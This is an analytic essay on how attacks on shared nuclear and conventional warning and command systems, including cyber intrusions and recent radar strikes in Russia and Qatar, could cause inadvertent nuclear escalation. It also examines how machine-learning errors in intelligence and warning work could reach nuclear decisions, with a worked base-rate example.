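*The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a 2021 paper by Bahney and Péczeli for STRATCOM, lists the weapons that could attack shared satellites. China has a ground-launched missile for destroying satellites in low orbit and units that train with such missiles. It probably also wants weapons that can reach geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where the United States keeps warning and communications satellites. China is developing jammers against several frequency bands, including the protected band that AEHF satellites use. Russia delivered a laser weapon to its Aerospace Forces in 2018, and the Russian Defence Ministry says the laser can fight satellites and covers the movements of mobile missiles. The United States has a system for jamming satellite communications.

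Bahney and Péczeli expect leaders to find such weapons tempting early in a crisis, before much shooting has begun. An attack that is reversible or affects only one region kills nobody and stays out of public view. The victim may need time to work out who did it. A leader seeking a better bargaining position could see this as a modest risk, while officers on the other side wonder whether someone has begun to disable their nuclear command.

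### Crisis instability

Crisis instability is the pressure on a state to act because it fears that it will soon lose its nuclear forces. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes a scenario in which an attack on a shared system could cause it. During a conventional war, the United States destroys Russian early-warning radars to protect its own satellites, which leaves a gap in Russia's ability to detect incoming missiles. Russian leaders already fear that the United States might try to disarm them, perhaps with conventional weapons alone, and use missile defences to intercept any missiles that survived. They could easily conclude that their nuclear forces are the next target.

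Russian leaders might then send mobile missiles out of their garrisons, put bombers on alert, or threaten nuclear use to make the United States stop its attacks. Russia would consider these measures defensive, but the United States could mistake them for preparations to strike first. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if it lost its radars or they detected an attack. Acton and colleagues think that in extreme circumstances Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to terrify the United States into backing down.

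China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust the promise. Foreign experts trust it less, so American officers might still misread why Chinese missiles are leaving their bases.

The United States could cause the same fear by accident. Some Chinese nuclear missiles look much like conventional ones, so an aircrew trying to destroy a conventional missile might hit a nuclear one. At sea, a Chinese or Russian commander may not be able to tell whether American forces are hunting his attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

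### Misinterpreted warning

The United States is less likely to fear for its forces because it trusts its second-strike capability. Acton argues that attacks on US shared systems would still be dangerous because Washington might wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, a problem he calls misinterpreted warning.

In the European war described above, Russia blinds the satellites to get conventional missiles past regional defences. But the same satellites also support the defences that protect American territory against a small nuclear attack. An American officer could therefore interpret the blinding as preparation for a limited nuclear strike on the United States. Inspecting the satellites wouldn't reveal Russia's intent, because the damage would look the same in either case.

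In its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the first Trump administration tried to deter non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems by threatening to consider using nuclear weapons in response. Acton doubts that the threat is credible, because a president who carried it out would risk tens or even hundreds of millions of deaths over satellites whose loss had killed nobody. If Russia or China assumed that the president was bluffing and attacked anyway, he would have to choose between showing that the threat was empty and starting a nuclear war. Bahney and Péczeli share this doubt and suggest vaguer wording. For example, a country could say that it regards its dual-use warning and communications systems as integral to supporting its nuclear forces.

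### The damage-limitation window

In a third scenario, nobody expects an immediate nuclear attack. China is fighting the United States in the Pacific and starts to disable American surveillance and warning satellites. American leaders correctly judge that China only wants to win the conventional war. But American nuclear strategy includes plans to limit damage to the country if the war turns nuclear, by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. Both tasks need very good sensors, for example to find mobile missiles. As China disables more of those sensors, the president may feel forced to act now or lose the option. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window.

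Acton thinks the president would be less likely to use nuclear weapons than to respond in other ways, such as by making a nuclear threat or launching conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China. But if the United States had until then avoided striking that far inside China to keep the war limited, Beijing would see those strikes as a serious escalation.

In a preface he later added to his 2018 article, Acton explained that he did not think damage limitation would work. He has long argued that the United States could not deprive Russia or China of the ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. The pressure arises because damage-limitation plans exist and political leaders may not understand how ineffective those plans would probably be. A president who was briefed realistically would have little reason to hurry, so the damage-limitation window seems to be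 the most speculative of Acton's three mechanisms. Unlike the other two, however, it can operate even if the victim reads the attacker's motive correctly.

### Espionage and malware in shared networks

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) argues that cyber operations cause mistakes that missile strikes generally don't. When a missile hits a radar, the owner at least knows that someone has attacked it.

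One route to escalation is espionage. A state that wants to know whether its rival is preparing a nuclear launch has good reason to break into the rival's command networks, even if its purpose is purely defensive. But when the victim finds the intruder's software, it must work out whether the software only copies data or can also disrupt the network, which may take longer than the crisis allows. Even if it were confident that the software only copies data, the victim would not be very reassured, because the intruder could use the same weakness to attack. The theft alone may alarm the victim if the data could reveal where its mobile missiles are.

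Cyber espionage also differs from satellite photography in that a state that discovers spyware in its command network knows for certain that some of its defences have failed. Soldiers who hide a missile under camouflage generally never find out whether the camouflage worked, unless an enemy attacks the missile.

Malware can also spread to nuclear systems from conventional ones. A state might attack the network its enemy uses for conventional air operations without knowing that this network is connected to a shared warning or communications system. To predict where the malware will spread, the attacker needs detailed intelligence about the enemy's networks, and it usually can't test the malware properly beforehand. Physically isolating the nuclear networks reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear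 or conventional weapons, and these systems could link nuclear and conventional networks.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, who worked at the White House, said American officials "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were in fact teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

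A state could make a similar mistake even without an intrusion. A skilled cyberattack may leave no trace, so a state that finds no evidence of one can't rule it out. During a crisis, operators might blame hackers for a failure caused by bad design or an old component, especially if they would otherwise have to take the blame themselves. Operators learn that a missile warning was false when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event would show them that a suspected cyberattack never happened.

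Experts disagree about how exposed nuclear networks are to cyberattack. In a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), three Russian specialists wrote that the command systems of strategic nuclear forces were isolated, well protected and probably not vulnerable. They worried more about the radio links to warning satellites, which an attacker might disable or use to create a false warning. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, said in 2016 that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous new non-nuclear threat, because they could paralyse the whole command system. Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" fanciful and thinks an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button". There is little public evidence for any of these views. The 1998 break-in shows that officials can misattribute an intrusion when they already expect a fight, but it isn't known to have involved nuclear systems.

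### What the critics deny

Kroenig and Massa argue that a leader who feared for his nuclear forces would not respond by using them. They think the literature on entanglement rests almost entirely on the often unstated assumption that a state would rather use its nuclear weapons than lose them. They call this a false dilemma because the leader could also surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons or send his submarines to sea. A nuclear attack would almost always be worse than these options, because an enemy with a secure second-strike capability could answer with devastating force. Firing only one or two weapons wouldn't help much either. A limited strike is frightening because more may follow, and a state about to lose its arsenal can't credibly threaten further strikes.

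They also doubt that such a leader would have time. If a state detects a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, it has about six minutes to identify the aircraft, tell its leader, get a decision, transmit the order and launch. In many cases, it wouldn't detect a stealthy American aircraft at all.

Acton's side can answer much of this, since he also thinks that threats, alerts and dispersal are more likely than nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa recommend nearly the same measures as safer alternatives, including nuclear brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately raises the risk of war so that the other side will back down. The two sides largely agree on what a frightened state would do next but disagree about how dangerous it would be. Kroenig and Massa themselves grant that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly increase the risk of a nuclear accident.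 The six-minute calculation applies to a bomber approaching its target. It has little bearing on a blinded satellite, because leaders could spend hours or days drawing the wrong conclusion from that.

Kroenig and Massa have a stronger argument about nuclear use itself. If it makes no sense to fire at a country that can retaliate, then Acton's argument depends on a leader who is desperate or badly mistaken. Kroenig and Massa reply that an irrational leader might launch for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday". But this reply doesn't cover a leader who reasons sensibly from a false belief. A president who wrongly thinks that warheads are on the way, and whose plans include launch under attack, could rationally consider launching. Attacks on shared warning systems could both encourage that belief and destroy the means of correcting it.

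Kroenig and Massa argue that nuclear-armed states have used and threatened dual-capable systems for decades without causing nuclear escalation, citing the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan. This record is evidence against the view that every dual-capable bomber or missile is a trigger for nuclear war. It is less relevant to Acton's main concern, because in none of these cases did one nuclear power destroy another's early-warning satellites during a war. Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States can plan to attack its enemies' dual-capable systems "without undue fear of inadvertent nuclear escalation", which is much bolder than the history supports, at least for command and warning systems.

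Snyder and Blanc argue that nuclear and conventional command systems have long been mixed and that a state could not fully separate them. They reviewed Cold War documents and concluded that American command systems were never substantially separate. The United States had a few nuclear-only assets, such as a system that used rockets to communicate with nuclear forces, but it was prepared to use any equipment that could command those forces. Snyder and Blanc found no evidence that fear of entanglement influenced these choices; planners cared mainly about whether the equipment would survive. Separation also might not reassure an enemy, because without constant, invasive inspections, Russia or China could hardly confirm that a supposedly nuclear-only satellite wasn't also helping American conventional forces.

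This history weakens one of Acton's four drivers, because sharing that already existed in the Cold War can't explain why the risk is growing now. Only increased sharing can, such as when the United States began using its warning satellites for conventional missions. The rest of his argument holds even if the old systems were shared, because it depends on enemies being able to attack shared systems without nuclear weapons. Snyder and Blanc agree that they increasingly can.

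Snyder and Blanc also describe several ways such attacks could lead to escalation. An American president might not know what the enemy was aiming at, or might escalate too early because the pattern of losses surprised him. Even redundancy, the usual remedy, has a drawback, because an enemy has less reason to spare a satellite that matters less. Their remedies, good design and honest briefing, are close to Acton's. Outsiders can't fully check Snyder and Blanc's historical evidence, because the longer study behind it, which they did for the Air Force, is not public.

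Bahney and Péczeli deny that dual-capable weapons and shared bases are the main danger, since the major powers lived with both throughout the Cold War. They think Russia would probably understand that an attack on a mostly conventional base need not signal an overwhelming strategic attack. Acton, Li and Zhao are more worried about such attacks, because the attacker might destroy nuclear weapons that it mistook for conventional ones or that were nearby. But Bahney and Péczeli agree with Acton about the danger of threats to shared command and warning systems, and are if anything more alarmed. They call these threats the key driver of instability and think that attacks on the systems early in a war could "very conceivably" lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation.

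### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. A satellite image from 23 May in TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) shows significant damage to the station's south-west-facing radar. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that month that Russia used such stations to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. The claim is open to doubt because the radars scan above the horizon for ballistic missiles. But if the official was describing Ukraine's real motive, the strike fits Acton's definition of an incidental attack. An American official told the same newspaper that the United States had expressed concern to Ukraine.

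In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into the country in trucks. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about half that. The targets included bombers that Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine and that can also carry nuclear weapons. According to the SBU, people chose the targets in advance, and human operators worked together with AI software during the attack. It said some drones used the software to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. The SBU's account doesn't establish how many drones depended on the software or whether the raid would have failed without it.

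Between the two attacks, in November 2024, President Vladimir Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine. Russia may now treat an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. It may also consider nuclear use if it has reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Russia also lowered its threshold for a nuclear response to conventional attack from a danger to the existence of the state, the standard in the 2020 version, to a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Moscow published the revision within days of an American decision to let Ukraine fire US-made long-range missiles into Russia, so that decision is a more likely reason for the timing than the radar strike six months earlier.

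Both versions of the doctrine allow for nuclear use if an enemy attack on critical sites would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. An early-warning radar and a bomber base are arguably both such sites, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either was attacked.

Russia lost part of its warning system and some of its bombers to conventional attacks, and its leaders showed restraint. This is evidence against the strongest fears about entanglement. It also suggests that Russia doesn't treat the conditions for nuclear use in its doctrine as automatic triggers, as Kroenig and Massa would have predicted. Russia's response to the attack on its bomber bases fits Bahney and Péczeli's expectation that it would tolerate strikes on bases that host both nuclear and conventional forces. However, the radar at Armavir is the kind of target that worries them most.

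However, a few attacks that didn't lead to nuclear use can't rule out a small risk. If each of three such attacks independently carried a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear use, all three would still pass without it about 86 per cent of the time. If the chance were 50 per cent, that would happen only about one time in eight. The Ukrainian experience therefore suggests that the risk per attack isn't high, but it is compatible with a risk that nobody would want to take repeatedly.

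The circumstances were also unusually mild. Crisis instability depends on the fear that a disarming strike will follow an attack on warning systems, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no realistic means of disarming Russia. Armavir is one station in a larger network, and Russia could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines. Moscow would see a simultaneous American attack on several radars and warning satellites very differently. We can also learn almost nothing from the episode about misinterpreted warning or the damage-limitation window, which Acton developed chiefly to explain how the United States might react.

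It is also hard to know whether Russia responded in less extreme ways. Acton expects states to disperse forces, raise alert levels or make threats more often than they use nuclear weapons, and the public might never learn of a temporary change in the readiness of Russian forces. Military planners elsewhere may still conclude that a state can attack nuclear warning systems without serious consequences. If they apply that lesson to a war between nuclear powers, Russia's restraint in 2024 and 2025 could make a more dangerous attack more likely.

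### Iran's strikes on American-made warning radars

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian forces hit the large AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar. TWZ reported that satellite images showed damage to at least one of its three faces, and The Aviationist (2026) judged from Al Jazeera's later photographs that the damage was worse than it had looked in the satellite images. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had used a missile, but Ynetnews reported that various assessments suggested an attack drone. Iran also appears to have destroyed a smaller American missile-defence radar in Jordan, and it damaged what seem to have been satellite communications terminals at the US naval base in Bahrain.

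The strikes support Acton's claim that a state at war will attack warning systems for conventional reasons. Iran wanted its missiles to get past the defences, and these radars helped to aim the interceptors. The strikes also add to his account of the weapons, which mainly covered anti-satellite, cyber and high-precision weapons held by great powers. TWZ assesses that a drone with a grenade-sized charge can put a large radar out of action for a long time. In 2013 the United States approved the sale of the radar in Qatar as part of a $1.1 billion package, but an attacker can now damage such a radar for far less.

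The Iranian case is a weak test of escalation, though. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to read the strikes as preparation for an Iranian nuclear attack. It is also not publicly known how much the radar in Qatar would contribute to warning of an attack by Russia or China.

An attack on the related radars in Greenland or at Fylingdales in Britain would be more dangerous. Russian specialists writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2017 judged that Russia could strike radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska with non-nuclear weapons, but that this might lead to escalation. After such a strike, the United States would have fewer radars to confirm or reject a satellite warning of a launch, and the warning would be believable because Russia has nuclear weapons.

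## Where machine learning is being added to surveillance and warning

A state's own engineers keep replacing the software in its shared warning system, which can change what its leaders learn from the system even if nobody attacks it. Some of the new software uses machine learning, which the American armed forces are using or considering for eight tasks between collecting sensor data and making a decision.

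| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Cueing sensors | First alerts, and a list of the sensors that are free | An instruction about where a radar or camera should look next |
| Detecting objects in imagery | Satellite photographs and drone video | Boxes around objects, each with a label such as "mobile launcher" and a confidence score |
| Classifying launches | Heat readings and radar tracks | A judgement that something is a missile, with its type and likely path |
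| Fusing reports | Reports from many sensors | One picture in which each object appears once |
| Flagging anomalies | A record of normal activity, and new data | An alert that something has changed |
| Predicting behaviour | Past movements, exercises and breakdowns | An estimate of what an enemy, or a machine, will do next |
| Summarising intelligence | Reports, messages and transcripts | A draft summary in plain language |
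| Recommending actions | A commander's aims, the state of the forces, intelligence about the enemy | Ranked targets, routes or plans |

Official statements rarely distinguish these tasks. "AI" may mean any of them, and often includes older rule-based software too. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that an executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in most official texts, so an announcement about "super intelligence" may concern a program that sorts maintenance records. The article also reports that Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the Air Force's equipment, will spend roughly six months cataloguing its data and its uses of AI. Outsiders can't expect to have a complete list of those uses while the command is still compiling its own.

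### From the sensor to a shared picture

No state can watch everything closely, so one sensor has to cue another. A satellite with a wide view detects something hot, and a radar or a camera with a narrower view then has to be pointed at the right spot. Machine learning could help choose among dozens of sensors at once, as in the missile-defence network that Hays imagines. As far as the public record shows, using it this way for nuclear warning is only a proposal.

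Object detection is much further along. A model trained on labelled images draws boxes around vehicles or buildings in new ones. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do this with drone video, because it was collecting more than its analysts could watch. An intelligence agency took the project over in 2022. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, cites Maven as an example of AI that the armed forces already use to process intelligence, and also cites a system that monitors the airspace around Washington. Maven isn't a nuclear system, but some of the vehicles that such software labels may be launchers for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

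Software that classifies missile launches still mostly follows rules, and human operators validate its results, as *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains. The paper adds that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning people can inspect and verify. A learned classifier would be harder to inspect and verify, but it might use more of the signal, such as how a plume's brightness changes over several seconds. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described better processing and verification of warning data as something that advances in AI could bring. This use, too, seems to be at the proposal stage.

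Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors into a single picture or estimate. The software has to decide, for instance, whether two radars are tracking the same aircraft or two different ones. NORAD's system for this, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and civilian government sensors, according to a 2021 news report that Mishra and Reiner cite. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and nobody at NORAD could see all of it together.

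Pathfinder is probably the clearest public case of machine learning in an entangled headquarters, since NORAD watches for ordinary aircraft and also judges whether North America is under nuclear attack. Pathfinder may not contribute to the formal attack assessment, because a display that helps officers follow air traffic could be separate from the certified equipment that carries a missile warning. But the same headquarters uses both, and an officer who has just looked at one will remember it when reading the other.

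Before confirming Admiral Richard Correll as Cotton's successor at STRATCOM in 2025, senators asked him about adding "non-traditional" sensors to the formal warning system. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he called this "mission critical" and cost-effective, because real-time data from a wider range of sources would make warnings more accurate. He didn't mention machine learning in his answer, but somebody has to reconcile the extra data within minutes, and commanders want machine learning for this kind of work.

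The senators' questions also show that responsibility is divided. Space Command now runs the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. The people who change the fusion software may therefore work for a different commander than those responsible for the nuclear warning.

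In August 2026, Correll told an intelligence conference in Tampa that the United States must fuse space sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better. He also said the country was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Many programmes never mature, and agencies keep intelligence data to themselves.

### From the picture to a choice

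A model that flags anomalies first learns what normal activity looks like. It might learn how many lorries usually stand outside a missile garrison on a weekday, and alert an analyst when there are three times as many. Correll says AI can flag such changes long before a human analyst could. He was describing a general capability rather than a named programme, so it's hard to tell how much of it is in daily use.

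Work on anomalies in the networks and machines of the nuclear system itself is easier to document. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, Cotton described a STRATCOM-led pilot project, ordered by Congress, to improve the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. He said that keeping these networks secure in the long run would also take machine learning and advanced data analytics, so that operators notice intrusions and respond in time. TechRadar reported in *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging* in August 2026 that the Air Force is also looking for an AI tool to help maintain its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, because the records are scattered across about 60 disconnected systems.

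Equipment faults are far easier to predict than government decisions. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, whom Trevithick quotes, wants to use historical data to anticipate faults in communications systems and plan repairs before something breaks. Engineers have many past breakdowns to learn from. A model meant to predict whether China is about to escalate would have little to train on, because there are few known cases of one nuclear power preparing to attack another.

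Supporters still hope that language models can help. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that the Pentagon should use them to understand how a conflict might escalate, although he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions. Correll likewise sees a use for AI in wargaming systems that quickly model possible missions. Neither use produces predictions in the sense that a launch detector does. A wargame that generates ten plausible ways for a crisis to develop may be very useful to a planner even if none comes true, but a reader further up the chain could mistake them for a forecast.

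Military personnel already use language models for everyday drafting and summarising. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would become available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's secure AI platform. OpenAI says about 3 million military and civilian personnel use the platform, while GovCIO Media reports nearly 2 million.

At least one summary of this kind may have nearly caused an international incident. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Pentagon, an AI-assisted intelligence report in the spring of 2026 wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told the reporters that, judging by public reports, an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot to help write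 the intelligence report. The outlet is not a strong source, and the details need better confirmation. If the account is right, though, the false claim about nuclear weapons came from an ordinary office tool that nobody had bought for nuclear purposes.

The United States has also used AI to help recommend actions in war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools helped them combine intelligence, prioritize targets and build strike packages (the combinations of aircraft and weapons for an attack). They also used AI in operations in Venezuela.

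For nuclear planning, such tools are still in development. In October 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM was working on "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". Explaining the aim a month later, he said that if the president asked him for a plan, he would much rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He said STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war on its own. He said he had in mind producing ISR reports more efficiently and knowing the status of his own forces.

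Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, has suggested using AI much closer to the weapons, to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces that would carry out a strike. Neuman thinks a human operator could no longer do this in a network where signals travel in a hundred directions and an enemy may have compromised some of the paths. A launch order would depend on the route the software chose, though the software wouldn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neuman presented this as his own vision in March 2025, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone has built it.

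### Stated plans and actual priorities

American officials have become much more open about wanting AI in the nuclear system. The 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* didn't mention AI and referred only to new technologies for displaying information and analysing data, according to Mishra and Reiner. In 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" machine learning to speed up human decisions. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Correll has since listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside the modernization of nuclear command, as Exchange Monitor reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

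These statements don't show how much STRATCOM has installed. Cotton also told the senators that he needed more data scientists, and he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting machine learning in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that it was not yet in use throughout his systems.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, although work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continues. The department is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp name Iran as the most notable recent case in which AI supported intelligence analysis and planning.

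Their assessment fits the rest of the evidence. Militaries already use AI to detect objects and support conventional strike planning, and they use language models for drafting. Learned launch classifiers and AI routing of nuclear orders remain ideas. The difference makes sense because nuclear systems have to pass a slow certification process and a fault in one could be catastrophic, while an army headquarters can try a new tool one month and drop it the next.

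American nuclear command depends on some of the same intelligence as conventional operations. Cotton testified that the "Detect" part of the nuclear system consists of ground-based radars, satellites and "intelligence sources". GovCIO Media notes that STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which also serves conventional commanders. Machine learning is therefore being adopted fastest on the conventional side of systems that also inform nuclear decisions. If the Pentagon postponed every AI project with "nuclear" in its title, machine learning would still enter nuclear decisions through its intelligence reports.

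How often this happens is unknown. No public document traces a particular model's output from an analyst's screen to a nuclear briefing, and analysts may remove or correct much of it on the way. But the conventional and nuclear sides are becoming more closely connected by design. Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM and seven other commands were partway through a two-year test of how to plan conventional and nuclear operations together. He has also said that AI tools can help fuse those operations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. In the same remarks, he called for research into the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI could create in nuclear decisions.

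### China, Russia and other states

The public evidence about China and Russia is much thinner. Kimball claims in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems, but the claim doesn't identify any Chinese or Russian system. He heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for restraint. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Correll warned in August that potential adversaries can use frontier AI to improve cyber operations or to support targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions. He was describing what they could do, and he is also asking for more American AI.

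China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not show what software China uses in its radars or analysis centres. China's simpler command system may let it add machine learning to its warning systems sooner than the United States can, but we can only guess whether it has done so.

More is known about Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner describe an Israeli system called Gospel that processes battlefield data and makes tactical recommendations. As with the United States, the documented use is in conventional war.

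### The benefits claimed

Supporters' most basic claim is that machine learning can detect danger earlier. A satellite may photograph a missile base every day, but an analyst with forty bases to cover can't compare each new photograph with all the previous ones. A model can make those comparisons, and might notice that fuel trucks have arrived at three bases on the same morning. Correll also cites new weapons, such as hypersonic gliders and missiles that travel partly in orbit, as a reason to integrate warning data across classification levels. If one sensor loses a manoeuvring glider for a minute, that is less of a problem if software can pick up the glider's track from another sensor.

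Earlier detection could give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists, which also warns of destabilizing uses, accepts that AI could do this by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data. Even two extra minutes would help when a missile arrives in thirty. If software saved officers that much time in sorting sensor reports, they could use it to check the warning against another sensor, or the president could use it to think.

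It is less certain that anyone would use the time this way. Faster processing doesn't change the missile's flight time, and a staff that can prepare options in two minutes may ask for a decision sooner. Earlier intelligence, which can come days before an attack, would give leaders much more time than faster missile warning. But it would probably come from the same work that serves conventional forces, so the most beneficial use of machine learning may also be the one that influences nuclear decisions with the least supervision.

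People would also miss fewer signals in data they already have. Cotton spoke of "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". The best evidence is from NORAD, whose operators had the sensors before Pathfinder but couldn't see all the data together. They can reportedly assess threats faster now. In nuclear warning, a weak radar track that means little by itself might similarly help to show that a satellite's alert was false. More data is as valuable for dismissing a false alarm as for confirming a real attack, and this seems to be the strongest argument that machine learning could make warning safer.

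Software also doesn't get tired. In a regional war, crews may have to judge hundreds of launches in a day, any of which could matter to the president. A model applies the same standard to the first launch and the four-hundredth, which would let people save their attention for the odd cases. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis which found that misidentification had caused about half of the civilian casualties it examined from American operations in Afghanistan. That is evidence that people make serious errors, but not that a model would make fewer of them in missile warning, where the training examples are different and much rarer.

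The case for using machine learning in cyber defence is easier to accept. Nuclear networks produce far more traffic than people can watch, and a model that detects an unusual login at night can alert a technician without touching the warning data. It could also reduce one of the dangers Acton describes, in which operators in a crisis blame hackers for a component failure. If monitoring software could show within minutes that an old power supply had failed, the president wouldn't have to wonder whether an enemy had begun to disable his nuclear command. But the software would have to recognise ordinary faults as reliably as intrusions, because a false report of an intruder in a nuclear network would itself be alarming.

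## How a machine-learning error can travel to a nuclear decision

A false report can alarm a nuclear commander even if it starts far from any nuclear network. In a hypothetical conventional war between two nuclear powers, one side's army headquarters uses a machine-learning model to look for enemy missile launchers in satellite images. The enemy's missiles can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. A satellite photographs six heavy trucks with raised cranes, which enemy engineers are using to repair a bridge. The model labels the trucks as mobile launchers preparing to fire, with a confidence score of 0.91.

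The headquarters has set the model to raise alerts easily, because a missed launcher could kill its soldiers, while a false alert only wastes a drone flight. The alert goes into a fusion program, which looks for other reports about the same place. It finds one from an hour earlier, when a different model labelled vehicles in a drone video as possible launchers. The program merges the two reports into one entry and raises the confidence score, because two sensors appear to have detected the same thing. But engineers trained both models on the same set of labelled images, which contained hardly any cranes, so both models could mistake a crane for a launcher.

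In the evening, an officer uses a language model to condense the day's entries into a page. The model turns an entry about six "probable" launchers, which no analyst has checked, into a statement that six launchers are preparing to fire. The summary goes to several headquarters, including the one that commands the nuclear forces. Officers there read it as the army's considered intelligence. They don't know that a model supplied the label, or that both sightings depend on the same training images.

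The nuclear commander would almost certainly not recommend a strike on the basis of one page of intelligence, but he might disperse his bombers, and the enemy might notice. If a warning satellite then detected a burst of heat near the bridge, officers would compare the alert with a map that already showed six launchers there. They might be quicker to mistake a burning fuel truck for a missile than they would have been the day before.

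Every step in this example is ordinary staff work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who used to run Project Maven, warns of a similar sequence, in which an error in a conventional or intelligence system could spread through connected systems until it affects a nuclear decision. The leaders making that decision may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, he warns. He is particularly worried about language models, because text generated for a non-nuclear purpose can end up in nuclear planning with no note of where it came from.

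Shanahan gives an insider's warning but doesn't document a case. The nearest public one is the AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, whose details remain uncertain. He also accepts that some of these effects may differ little from those before AI. Intelligence officers have always misidentified trucks and dropped caveats. Machine learning changes how often the same mistake recurs. If one analyst mistakes a crane for a launcher, a colleague may well recognize it as a crane. A model would probably repeat the mistake with every similar crane, in every headquarters that had installed it.

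### What an alert is worth

How often such alerts are right depends heavily on how rarely the enemy prepares to fire. In an example with invented numbers, the enemy is preparing to fire in 1 of every 10,000 observations. The satellite model detects 95 per cent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of all other observations.

In a million observations there are 100 real preparations, and the model detects 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, because even 1 per cent of 999,900 is a lot. Only 95 of its 10,094 alerts are right, or about 0.9 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

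P(real | alert) = (0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

The alert is still useful because it raises the estimated probability of a real launch preparation by a factor of about 94. That is a good reason to send a drone to the bridge, but not to tell a nuclear commander that launchers are preparing to fire.

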